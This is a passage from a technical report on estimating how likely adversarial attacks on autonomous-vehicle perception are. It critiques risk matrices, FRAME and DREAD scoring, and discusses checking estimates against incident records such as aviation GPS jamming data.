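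Leaving out a metric shows how the ranking might look to an attacker who doesn't care about it. A state may not care about cost, and 3D objects tie for first place when cost is left out. Patches tie for first when stealth is left out, which may suit a protester who wants publicity.

Changing a rating can affect the score more than changing the values. Projected light gets the worst rating on all three metrics, but Kühr and colleagues rate such attacks much higher and identify two that need only standard equipment and minimal expertise. If an assessor rated projection as cheap and easy to deploy but still conspicuous, its score would rise from 0.04 to 0.33, the same as for 3D objects. For the attacker in *SLAP*, projection would be stealthier than a patch because the effect disappears when the projector is off.

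Researchers could measure some of these properties instead of assigning ratings. Zhang, Chen and Xiong showed 100 people driving scenes with and without physical attacks to test whether they noticed the tampering. Similar surveys could replace the high, medium and low ratings for stealthiness, although they would not measure how much attackers care about being noticed.

### Other ways to estimate likelihood of use

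#### Asking experts

In a structured expert elicitation, assessors ask specialists to estimate a quantity, such as the number of attempts to mislead robotaxis in a given city next year, and to give a range around the estimate. They can also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence implies.

The main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Because so few attacks are known, the questions would have to come from related subjects, such as vandalism or car theft, and an expert who does well on those may not be good at predicting adversarial attacks. The estimate also depends on how assessors combine the answers. If three experts expect 0.1, 1 and 10 attempts a year, the ordinary average is 3.7, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest answer, is 1. Asking separately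 about motive, willingness to act and choice of method would at least show where the experts disagree.

#### Modelling attackers and defenders as players in a game

A game model derives the attacker's choice from what each side could gain or lose. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can either hide a real sign, worth 10 to them, or create a false one, worth 4. The manufacturer can protect against only one of these attacks, the protection works perfectly, and the manufacturer loses whatever the attacker gains.

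If neither side can see the other's choice, the manufacturer does best by protecting against hidden signs with a probability of 10/14, or 71%. The attacker does best by creating a false sign with the same probability, even though hiding a sign is worth more, because the manufacturer usually protects against it. The attacker's average gain is about 2.9.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* stresses that the result depends on who moves first and whether the game repeats. The manufacturer normally moves first because it sells the car before anyone attacks it. If the attacker can find out which protection the car has, the manufacturer should protect against hiding, and the attacker will create false signs every time and gain 4. The manufacturer can then move again by updating the software.

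A game model therefore needs estimates of each type of attacker's gains, costs and chance of being caught, and of what each side knows. These estimates are easier to make for a fraudster than for a prankster, whose gain has no obvious monetary value.

#### Attack graphs with probabilities

A Bayesian attack graph is a Bayesian network, like the one described earlier for drones, whose events are the steps of an attack. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs* (Behfarnia and Eslami, 2019) uses a related method to assess the risk from false GPS signals. Its graph consists of countermeasures, and the attack succeeds if none of them detects the false signal.

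Some of the probabilities come from effort ratings. One check on the signal gets 7 of 12 possible points under EVITA, and this is treated as a 7/12, or 58%, probability of detecting an attack. The points describe expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, and nothing shows that they correspond to a detection rate. Testing the check would give a better figure.

In Behfarnia and Eslami's results, the probability that an attack gets through falls from 5.3% with one group of countermeasures to 0.008% with six. When they allow for 10% errors in the countermeasures, the figure for six rises about 17-fold, to 0.13%. Small errors matter more with more groups because they accumulate.

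The result, which Behfarnia and Eslami call the "likelihood" of the threat, is only the probability that an attack succeeds once someone has launched it. As with the drone network, the probability that someone attempts an attack has to come from another source.

Drawing the graph may be relatively easy. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* presents graphs that trace how errors spread through a vehicle but don't include probabilities. For the paper, 15 security experts reviewed graphs of attacks they knew well. At least 90% considered the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, and 73% thought an expert could draw one in under an hour. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

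#### Asking how frequent attacks would have to be

Assessors can also turn the question round and calculate how common attacks must be before a defence is worth having. Raff and colleagues do this for models hardened against adversarial attacks, which usually make more ordinary errors. If all errors cost the same and training costs are ignored, the break-even point is:

*p* = *z* ÷ *A*

Here *p* is the share of inputs that are adversarial, *A* is the normal model's accuracy and *z* is the accuracy lost by hardening it. The calculation assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the hardened model is wrong no more often on adversarial inputs than on others.

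Suppose hardening lowers a sign detector's accuracy from 95% to 94%. Hardening is worthwhile if at least one sign in 95 is adversarial, which is far more than anyone would expect on a public road. But an attacker can choose a dangerous junction, so errors caused by attacks may do more harm than ordinary ones. If they do 100 times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about one adversarial sign in 9,400.

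The result also depends on the defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* reproduces a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. Assessors still have to judge whether the attack rate exceeds such a threshold, but that is easier than estimating the exact rate. A defence that does not reduce accuracy, such as checking signs against an existing map, could be worthwhile at a much lower attack rate.

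### The case for relying on feasibility alone

Some assessors may prefer to leave motive out because, as noted earlier for aircraft, intentions can change faster than designs. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the Denver incidents began in September 2026, when Waymo started its service there. Placing a cone in front of a car was just as easy in August, but Waymo had no passengers there to inconvenience and was not yet a new competitor to resent. An assessor who had lowered the rating in August for lack of a motive would have been wrong within weeks.

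Feasibility is also easier to check than motive, because a test team can try an attack and record the time, skill and equipment it needs. Testing can't rule out that someone will want to carry out the attack, and one person with an unusual motive may be enough. Manufacturers also have a financial interest in assuming that no such person exists.

However, feasibility alone is not enough to prioritize among attacks that are all easy. Copying a published patch and covering a sign with a bag both rate as highly feasible, even if one happens every week and the other never does. Treating them alike could lead a manufacturer to spend money on hardening its detector when a map check would protect against both.

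Recording motive separately avoids some of these problems. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a risk assessment of cars that rely on cloud services, lists the attacker's motivation alongside capability and opportunity. Keeping motive separate lets an assessor update it when a new service launches or a labour dispute begins, without repeating the feasibility tests. A known motive could then raise an attack's priority, but the absence of one would be a weak reason to lower the priority of an easy attack that could kill someone.

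## Combining the ratings into one score, and why methods disagree

To rank attacks, an assessor has to combine several ratings into one score. The rule used can change the ranking even when the ratings stay the same, and methods also differ in which ratings they include. One published method gives an attack with a projector the highest possible risk, while another ranks projectors joint last.

### What happens when categories become numbers

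Low, medium and high are ordered categories, so an assessor knows that medium is more than low, but not how much more. To multiply them, the assessor has to assign numbers, which imply differences that nobody has measured.

Suppose the four levels of impact and of feasibility are numbered 1 to 4, and an attack's score is its impact multiplied by its feasibility. An attack with severe impact and very low feasibility scores 4 × 1 = 4, and one with moderate impact and medium feasibility scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the top level counts as 10 instead of 4, the order of the levels doesn't change, but the severe attack scores 10 and ranks above the moderate one.

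A matrix avoids the multiplication, but filling in its cells takes the same kind of judgement. The example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a risk value of 2 both to severe impact with very low feasibility and to moderate impact with low feasibility. The matrix that Kühr and colleagues use for camera attacks gives both a 1.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 such problems. They include range compression, where very different risks share a category, and risk inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher rating. An illustrative example shows both. Suppose that medium feasibility means 0.1–1 successful attacks a year, major impact means €10,000–100,000 of damage per attack, and severe impact means €100,000–1 million. The ISO example matrix then gives these results:

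| Attack | Successes per year | Damage per success | Expected damage per year | Impact, feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | €90,000 | €81,000 | Major, medium | 3 |
| B | 0.11 | €110,000 | €12,100 | Severe, medium | 4 |
| C | 0.11 | €11,000 | €1,210 | Major, medium | 3 |

A and C tie, although A does 67 times as much damage as C. B ranks above A but does less than a sixth of A's damage. Ties are common because the score has so few possible values. If attacks were spread evenly across the matrix's 16 cells, two attacks picked at random would tie about a quarter of the time.

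The risk values also look more precise than they are, since a 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that such rankings can hide important information when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others.

The best-known critique is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when probability falls as impact rises. Suppose probability and damage both run from 0 to 1, and a simple matrix rates a risk as low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above. Suppose also that the two always add up to 0.75:

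- An attack with probability 0.4 and damage 0.35 has an expected damage of 0.14 and is low risk.
- An attack with probability 0.6 and damage 0.15 has an expected damage of 0.09 and is medium risk.

Under these assumptions, every attack rated low-risk does more expected damage than every attack rated medium-risk. Attacks on vehicles could follow a similar pattern if the easy ones mostly cause nuisance and the dangerous ones take more effort.

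### The defence of matrices as sorting tools

Supporters of matrices usually defend them as a quick way to sort work. Julian Talbot (2018), who also lists Cox's objections, considers them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that practitioners at a talk by Bratvold, a critic of matrices, called them good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold asked why the goal should be to keep risk management simple.

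The defence is reasonable if analysts use the matrix only to decide which attacks to examine first. In the example above, the team would lose some time by testing attack B before attack A, but it would still reach A. The defence is much weaker if a low value ends the analysis, because a wrong value may then go unnoticed. Cox also notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

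Krisper recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For vehicles, that would require estimates of how often people attempt each attack, and those estimates are mostly guesses. An assessor could still calculate with a range of guesses, which at least makes the uncertainty visible.

### How FRAME calculates a score

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present an automated method for scoring attacks on machine-learning systems. It uses formulas instead of a matrix and includes the attack success rate, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. FRAME works in seven steps:

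1. **Questionnaire.** Someone who knows the system describes it and chooses one type of attacker. They then rate how easy the conditions are for that attacker and how severe each kind of harm would be. The answers become numbers from 0 to 1.
2. **Feasibility.** Each attack on a fixed list depends on certain conditions, such as being able to alter the training data. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions, then multiplies the result by a score for how easily the attacker can trigger the attack. It does this separately for physical and digital attacks.
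3. **Scaling.** FRAME takes the logarithm of each feasibility value, so that very high values do not dominate. It then rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
4. **Success rate.** FRAME looks up published success rates for the same kind of attack on the same kind of system. If it finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight.
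5. **Likelihood.** The likelihood *L* is the scaled feasibility multiplied by the success rate. FRAME combines the digital and physical values as 1 − (1 − *L*digital) × (1 − *L*physical).
6. **Impact.** FRAME combines the severity scores of all the harms the attack can cause into one impact value *I*.
7. **Final score.** The score is 10 × *L* × *I*, up to a maximum of 10.

FRAME's "likelihood" estimates whether the chosen attacker could carry out the attack successfully, not whether anyone would try, so it differs from likelihood of use. The questionnaire answers are ordered categories, from very low to very high, so FRAME still multiplies categories as if they were measurements.

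The printed impact formula contains a mistake. For harms with severities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it reads:

*I* = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

According to the text, impact should rise with the number of harms and their severity, but this formula makes it fall. A single harm with a severity of 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and one with a severity of 0.2 gives 0.8. Subtracting the product from 1 would match the description. In the example that Shapira and colleagues describe in detail, the harms that worried the system's owners most ranked highest, so the mistake may be only in the paper, not the software.

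### A worked example

Suppose FRAME scores three patches that an attacker could put on a stop sign. The harm has a severity of 0.8, the corrected formula gives an impact of 0.8, and the attacker has no digital access. All inputs are illustrative.

For a patch made on a public model, two conditions score 0.8 and 0.5, and the ease of triggering the attack physically scores 0.5. The feasibility is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, the highest of the three, so it becomes 1 after scaling. With a success rate of 30%, the final score is 10 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 2.4.

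| Patch | Feasibility | Scaled feasibility | Success rate | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made on a public model | 0.2 | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Refined on a rented car | 0.1 | 0.67 | 40% | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| Made with leaked training data | 0.025 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The patch made with leaked data scores 0 even though it is possible and works nine times out of ten. The scaling always gives 0 to the least feasible attack, even if every attack on the list is easy.

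Each score also depends on which other attacks are on the list. Suppose the list also includes poisoning the training data, which is impossible for this attacker and has a feasibility of 0. Because zero has no logarithm, FRAME adds a small constant to every feasibility value. If the constant is one in a million, the scores change as follows:

| Attack | Score without poisoning on the list | Score with poisoning on the list |
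|---|---|---|
| Patch made on a public model | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Patch refined on a rented car | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Patch made with leaked training data | 0 | 6.0 |
| Poisoning the training data | – | 0 |

Adding an impossible attack reversed the order of the three patches, although nothing about them changed. FRAME always starts from its full list of attacks, so one questionnaire answer that makes an attack impossible could reorder the others.

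The rescaling can also cancel out the answer about physical access. If that answer is the same for every physical attack, as the formula implies, it adds the same amount to every logarithm, and the rescaling removes it. Changing the answer from 0.5 to 0.1 would leave the scores in the first table the same, even though the attacker would find it much harder to reach the sign.

FRAME's adjustment for defences has a different flaw. It multiplies the original score, which already includes a success rate, by the success rate that remains after the defence. A defence that left a 30% success rate unchanged would still cut the score by 70%.

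### How well Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems, none of them a vehicle. The systems rank product reviews, detect malware in email, steer mobile network traffic, rank image quality, direct satellite beams and judge whether products are relevant.

Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with FRAME's top five attacks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The specialists saw FRAME's ranking before giving a joint rating, so the rating shows that they found the ranking plausible, but not that they would have produced it independently.

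A language model extracted the success rates from published papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. The papers may also count success differently. For the product-review system, FRAME gave the fourth and fifth attacks scores of 2.737 and 2.682, but the inputs are too uncertain to support such a small difference.

FRAME's most useful feature for assessing a vehicle may be its collection of published success rates. An assessor could use it to find relevant experiments and then read the original studies.

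### Averages and fixed rules

DREAD, an older scoring method, averages its ratings instead of multiplying them. The name stands for the five things it rates: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses DREAD to score 42 threats to self-driving cars. The scores run from 2.4 to 3.8 and take only nine different values, with six threats tied for the highest. Three of the printed scores do not match the average of their ratings. For example, the ratings for an attack on the car's modem average 3.2, but the printed score is 2.6.

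A printed patch fits two of the 42 entries. "Adversarial visual input" scores 3.8 and shares first place, while "tampering with the environment", which includes printed images, scores only 2.8. Most of the difference comes from exploitability and affected users, both rated 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second. An analyst's choice of entry could move the same patch from joint first place to the bottom half of the list.

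DREAD has no rating for whether anyone would want to carry out an attack. Wong Paz and colleagues score smashing or blocking the sensors at 2.8, but comment that they do not expect it to happen often.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) replaces much of the arithmetic with fixed rules. An assessor scores a system's security controls from 0 to 3, based on evidence such as configuration files. The rules draw on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and give each attack technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3.

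A defence that requires several controls is rated by its weakest control, or by its strongest if the controls can replace one another. If any essential defence is missing, attack feasibility is at its highest level. These rules use only the order of the levels, so they avoid having to choose numbers for categories. Huang and colleagues also proved that strengthening a control can never raise the feasibility level, and they state that the levels are not probabilities.

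Fixed rules can still produce unhelpful results. Under the original rules, the five software projects that Huang and colleagues assessed had totals ranging from 198 to 324. When they made every control compulsory, all five projects got the maximum total of 324, and improving eight controls did not change the totals.

None of the five projects is a vehicle, although one provides object detectors. The scored controls mainly cover areas such as software updates, access to online services and incident response, so a good score would be weak evidence that a detector can withstand an adversarial patch on a sign.

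### Whether assessors using the same method agree

Fixed rules give the same result for the same inputs, but people still provide those inputs. To check how consistently they do so, Huang and colleagues had a second assessor rescore 15 controls in each of two projects. The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised larger differences.

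Huang and colleagues consider these disagreements too small to have much effect on the feasibility levels. The effect may be larger than they suggest, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor scored a control as 0 and the other scored it higher, and a 0 can be enough to push feasibility to its highest level. They compared the assessors' scores for the controls but not the resulting feasibility levels.

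Users report similar problems with CVSS, the vulnerability scoring system that ISO/SAE 21434 offers as one way to rate feasibility. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of the evaluators surveyed considered the system inconsistent, but 80% found it useful. They took about five minutes per assessment on average.

There appears to be no published study in which several assessors rated the same adversarial attack on a vehicle. If two analysts had an independent 60% chance of agreeing on each of the five attack-potential factors, they would agree on all five only about 8% of the time. Their totals might still fall in the same feasibility band, because the bands are wide. A manufacturer could measure agreement cheaply by having several analysts independently rate the same ten published attacks.

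### Two rankings that contradict each other

Kühr and colleagues rate camera attacks by impact and feasibility, while Chakraborty and Chen score types of attack by how attractive they would be to an attacker. Their results for similar attacks differ widely:

| Attack | Kühr and colleagues (1 to 5) | Chakraborty and Chen (up to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected image of a person | 5 | 0.04 |
| Laser that interferes with traffic-light recognition | 4 | 0.04 |
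| Specially crafted prints and stickers | 2–3 | 0.67 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sound aimed at a camera | 1 | 0.04 |

The two papers disagree about projection, lasers and sound mainly because their methods count different things. Both cite the same experiments for these three, so differences between the experiments cannot explain the disagreement.

Kühr and colleagues include the attacker's knowledge and the distance from which the attack works in their score. The projector attack needs an expert (6 points) and specialised equipment (4 points), but it needs no knowledge of the model and works from far enough away to score 0 for distance. Its total is 10 points, which rates as high feasibility. RP2, one of the sign attacks that researchers later tried on commercial cars, needs only standard equipment, but its designers assumed full knowledge of the model, which alone scores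 11 points. Its total is 20 points, which rates as low feasibility.

Chakraborty and Chen consider an attack's cost, how easy it is to deploy and how conspicuous it is, and a projector does worse than a patch on all three.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what drives each ranking. As with the sticker in the earlier example, RP2's risk value would rise from 2 to 4 if it worked without inside knowledge. The projector would still be one level higher because Kühr and colleagues rate its impact as severe and RP2's as major. Chakraborty and Chen do not score impact.

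The patch would still score higher than the projector if Chakraborty and Chen's score included knowledge. Even if the patch got the worst value for knowledge (1/3) and the projector the best (1), the patch would score 0.22 and the projector 0.04.

Distance hardly matters when comparing the projector with RP2, because it accounts for only one point. It matters much more for the sound attack, which scores 10 points because the original researchers tested it from within 10 centimetres. Both methods rank the sound attack lowest, but Chakraborty and Chen do so because of its cost, difficulty and visibility.

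The two lists' categories match only partly. Chakraborty and Chen give all laser attacks one score, although some need an expensive rig and others only standard equipment. Their top-ranked attack is an ordinary printed picture, such as a poster of a person. The other list has no equivalent, since its printed images contain specially crafted patterns. It also lacks many general-purpose patches.

Which ranking is better for a particular vehicle depends on the attacker the assessor has in mind. The ranking by Kühr and colleagues would better suit a well-funded group that can hide its equipment, since cost and visibility may matter little to such a group. Chakraborty and Chen's ranking fits a casual attacker who wants a cheap, quick attack.

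Some attacks would rank high with either method. A poster of a person needs no expertise, special equipment or knowledge of the model. Under Kühr and colleagues' scoring, it might get only 1 point, for being placed within 10 metres of the car. That would make its feasibility high, and its risk value would be 4 if a sudden stop counted as a major impact. Chakraborty and Chen give it their maximum score of 1. A manufacturer unsure which attacker to expect could therefore start by testing how its cars respond to such posters.

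## Checking the estimates against real incidents

Only a count of real attacks can test an estimate of how often people will attack. There are very few recorded attacks on learned components in vehicles, but existing records would probably miss most attacks, so their absence from the records is weak evidence that they are rare. Records are fuller for satellite-navigation interference, car theft and obstructed robotaxis, although none of these closely resembles an adversarial patch.

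### What a test of the estimates would require

An assessor's estimates are well calibrated if they agree with the frequencies people later observe. Suppose an assessor gives each of 100 robotaxi fleets a 10% chance of an attack in the coming year. If the estimates are well calibrated, attackers should strike about ten of the fleets. Checking this takes several kinds of data:

- the number of attempts, including failed ones
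- how many attempts made the learned component err, and how many changed what the vehicle did
- the resulting injuries and damage
- the exposure, such as trips, kilometres or vehicle-years
- the original estimate, with its date

Checking an estimate against real incidents requires a count of failed attempts, because five crashes could result from five attempts or from 5,000, and the two cases need different defences. It also requires the date of the rating, because a rating raised after an attack is not a correct forecast of that attack.

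A manufacturer that rates an attack as high-risk will usually defend against it. If the attack then never happens, the rating may look too high, even though it prompted the defence that kept attackers away. The record therefore also has to include what the manufacturer changed and when.

Feasibility ratings are not probabilities, so an assessor cannot calibrate them in this sense, but could still check their order against real incidents. If people carry out attacks rated "high" no more often per million trips than attacks rated "low", the ratings do not help predict which attacks people will use, even if they correctly describe the effort each attack takes.

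Estimates for rare attacks also take a long time to test. If the true chance of an attack is 10% per fleet per year, there is a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 fleet-years. An assessor would need 29 fleet-years without an attack to reject the 10% estimate at the usual 5% significance level, and 299 to reject an estimate of 1%.

Researchers have rarely attempted such tests, even for conventional cyberattacks. AlHarmali and colleagues reviewed 28 methods for assessing cyber risk in systems such as power grids, ships and cars. Of these, 25 had been demonstrated only in case studies, 15 inspired by simulations or test rigs and ten by the developers' own knowledge. The other three had been tried on real systems, but their developers did not compare the ratings with later incidents. None of the 28 methods had been thoroughly tested for accuracy or for whether different assessors would get the same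 results.

### Where an attack would leave a record

The reviews of attacks on vehicle perception described earlier cover experiments by researchers, so they cannot show whether anyone has maliciously misled a vehicle on a public road. To confirm such a case, investigators would have to find the patch before someone removed it, show that the car's software errs with the patch and not without it, and find evidence that someone intended the error. Regulators may be able to help test the software, because European market surveillance rules described by Fernández Llorca and colleagues let authorities retest production vehicles.

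Several public sources could contain a confirmed attack, but nobody designed them to count attacks on learned components:

| Source | What it collects | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Crashes that companies have to report to the road safety regulator, NHTSA | Errors without a crash, and tampering that nobody noticed |
| Automotive vulnerability and incident collections | Software weaknesses, and hacks and thefts that became public | Attacks that involve no break-in to a computer |
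| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI | Events that nobody publicised |
| MITRE ATLAS | Selected case studies of attacks on AI systems | Most attacks, since it is a catalogue of techniques and not a count |
| Aviation occurrence reports | Events that crews and operators report | Perception errors with no obvious outside cause |

The crash reports are the most systematic of these sources for cars because reporting is compulsory. But they omit attacks that don't cause a crash, such as when a patched sign makes a car run through an empty junction. If the car does hit something, the company may mistake the attack for graffiti and an ordinary detector error, and a road crew may clean the sign before anyone connects it with the crash.

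An illustrative calculation shows how few attacks might come to light. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts with patched signs:

1. In 200 of them, a car runs the sign.
2. In 20 of those, the result is serious enough for someone to file a report.
3. In 10 of those, an investigator examines the sign and recognises the patch.

The final count is 10, or 1% of the attempts and 5% of the successes. More investigators would help only with the last step, because 980 of the attempts never produce a report.

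Organisations also have reasons not to report attacks. A company that reports one admits that its vehicle is vulnerable and may give other attackers an idea. AlHarmali and colleagues consider the available datasets on industrial control systems unreliable because incidents are significantly under-reported. Even compulsory investigations often remain unfinished. IATA (2026), the international airline association, found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports on aircraft accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with international rules. The share ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States.

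Other counts are too high. Some automotive collections are compiled by companies that sell vehicle security services. These companies have the resources to search widely, but they also benefit commercially from a large total. Collections can also count researchers' demonstrations as incidents, such as a news story about a team that fooled a car with tape. If a collection lists 12 attacks on vehicle perception and 11 are demonstrations, it contains at most one malicious attack. The total may also rise from year to year only because researchers publish more papers. MITRE ATLAS labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise, and an assessor who uses another source should sort its entries the same way.

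Few of these sources report the total number of trips or miles driven or flown, so an assessor usually can't tell ten incidents in a million trips from ten in a billion. Company announcements sometimes include mileage that can be used to calculate a rate, provided it covers the same vehicles and dates as the incidents.

### What zero recorded attacks can show

An assessor who searches all these sources and finds no confirmed attack can still calculate how high the attack rate could be. The assessor should state the date of the search, since a single new case would change the result.

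If each trip has the same small probability *p* of an attack, the probability of seeing none in *N* trips is (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, or approximately *e*^(−*pN*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *pN* is about 3, so the upper bound is:

*p* = 3 ÷ *N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no attacks in 10 million trips, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million trips.

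The rule assumes that someone would have recognised every attack. If people recognise only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*d* × *N*). For 10 million trips, the illustrative results are:

| Share of attacks recognised | Upper bound per million trips | Attacks that could have gone unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | none |
| 10% | 3 | up to 30 |
| 1% | 30 | up to 300 |
| 0.1% | 300 | up to 3,000 |

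In the patched-sign example, people would recognise 1% of attempted attacks, so the upper bound on attempts is 300, a hundred times higher than if people recognised every attack. They would recognise 5% of successful attacks, so the upper bound on those is 60. An assessor who quotes an upper bound therefore has to say whether it applies to attempts or to successful attacks.

The share of attacks recognised is a guess, and often the least certain number in the calculation. A manufacturer could measure part of it by placing test patches on a closed course, without telling the staff who review the driving data, and counting how many they identify.

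Trips are a doubtful unit of exposure too. The rule treats every trip as a separate chance of an attack, but one patched sign that 50 susceptible cars pass each day for 30 days accounts for 1,500 trips. Counting by place and time may be more realistic. If the 10 million trips took place in four cities over five years, the exposure is only 20 city-years. The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 attacks per city per year if people recognise every attack, and 15 if they recognise 1%.

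### How a starting estimate changes the result

The rule of three uses no information except the count. An assessor who already has an estimate, perhaps from an expert elicitation, can combine it with the count using Bayes' rule. The calculation is simple if the assessor treats the starting estimate as if it came from earlier data, in which people saw *k*₀ attacks in *T*₀ million trips. After *k* recognised attacks in another *T* million trips, the new estimate is:

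rate per million trips = (*k*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*T*₀ + *d* × *T*)

Two hypothetical assessors start with different estimates. The optimist's is equivalent to having seen one attack in 10 million trips, and the pessimist's to having seen one in a million. Both then learn of 10 million trips with no recorded attack.

| Assessor | Starting estimate | New estimate if people recognise all attacks | New estimate if people recognise 1% |
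|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1 per million | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| Pessimist | 1 per million | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The assessors' estimates start a factor of ten apart. If people recognise every attack, the record of trips with no recognised attacks narrows that gap to less than a factor of two. If people recognise only 1% of attacks, 10 million such trips provide as much information as 100,000 fully observed ones, and the estimates still differ by a factor of nine. Each final estimate then depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed at the start, so a published figure should state that belief.

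Both calculations also assume a steady attack rate, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose a city sees no attempts for four years, then ten in the fifth year after someone publishes a patch design that anyone can print. The five-year average is two attempts a year, a fifth of the current rate.

One remedy is to restart the trip count when such a design appears. If cars have made only 500,000 trips since then, with no recorded attack, the upper bound is 6 per million trips even if people recognise every attack. That is 20 times the bound from 10 million trips, but it describes current conditions. AlHarmali and colleagues likewise warn that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because the factors behind them change. They recommend updating assessments continuously as incidents occur.

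### Satellite navigation, where aircraft record the interference

Interference with satellite navigation is the best comparison case because aircraft record its effects automatically. Jamming drowns out the weak signals from GPS and similar satellite systems, and spoofing replaces them with false ones that give the aircraft a wrong position. Like a physical attack on a camera, both work from outside the vehicle without access to its computers, but they target the navigation receiver, which is not a learned component.

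IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses flight data from more than 300 operators. From August 2021 to December 2025, their aircraft recorded about 1.5 million losses of the GPS signal in about 30.7 million flights. The rate roughly doubled over that period:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
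| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

An analyst who averaged these rates for 2021 to 2023 would have predicted 33 losses per 1,000 flights for 2024, but the actual rate was 70% higher. An analyst who then expected the same growth to continue would have predicted 79 for 2025, well above the provisional 57. Both forecasts missed even though they used far more data than anyone has about adversarial attacks.

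A count of incidents can overstate how much the danger to a single flight has grown. AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference* reports that the number of GPS losses rose by 220% from 2021 to 2024, according to data from the same IATA programme. That is 3.2 times as many losses, but the rate per flight only doubled. Both figures can be right if the programme recorded about 1.6 times as many flights in 2024 as in 2021, perhaps because more airlines had joined or because its 2021 data began in August.

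#### Losses, attempts and harm

Counting GPS losses does not give the number of attempted attacks. Besides jamming and spoofing, IATA lists solar storms and signal reflections as possible causes, and some jamming comes from faulty television transmitters. One deliberate act can also affect many aircraft. *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) reports that jamming between Denmark and Britain affected 140 aircraft in November 2026, and that a Russian warship was at the centre of the area. If the ship was responsible, an assessor could count this as one attack or as 140.

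Finding the source is difficult even when the effect is obvious. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst traced it to a ship in the Baltic Sea with its tracker switched off. Dozens of aircraft had trouble in and around Dutch airspace on 9 November, but Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, still described the jamming as suspected six days later. Investigators would have much less evidence of a misread road sign, since it may affect only one car and leave no radio signal to trace.

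The interference has rarely led to serious harm. Katola describes a Finnair flight whose crew had to climb again when interference disrupted their approach to Kuopio in Finland. They approached from another direction and landed on time. Worldwide, IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025. At the GPS loss rate in the table, those flights would have had about 2.2 million losses. Even if GPS loss had caused all 51 accidents, that would be about one accident per 43,000 losses.

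This ratio would be a poor guide for cars. Airline crews usually have time to switch to ground-based radio beacons or inertial navigation, or to ask air traffic controllers for directions. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A car approaching a junction has a few seconds to respond, and a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

#### Spoofing is harder to count than jamming

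Jamming is easy to recognise because the systems that need the signal stop working. Spoofing is more like an adversarial patch, since the equipment keeps working but gives false information, sometimes without a warning in the cockpit. IATA's automatic programme does not yet measure spoofing, though IATA is developing a way to do so. For now, spoofing figures come from incident reports and outside estimates.

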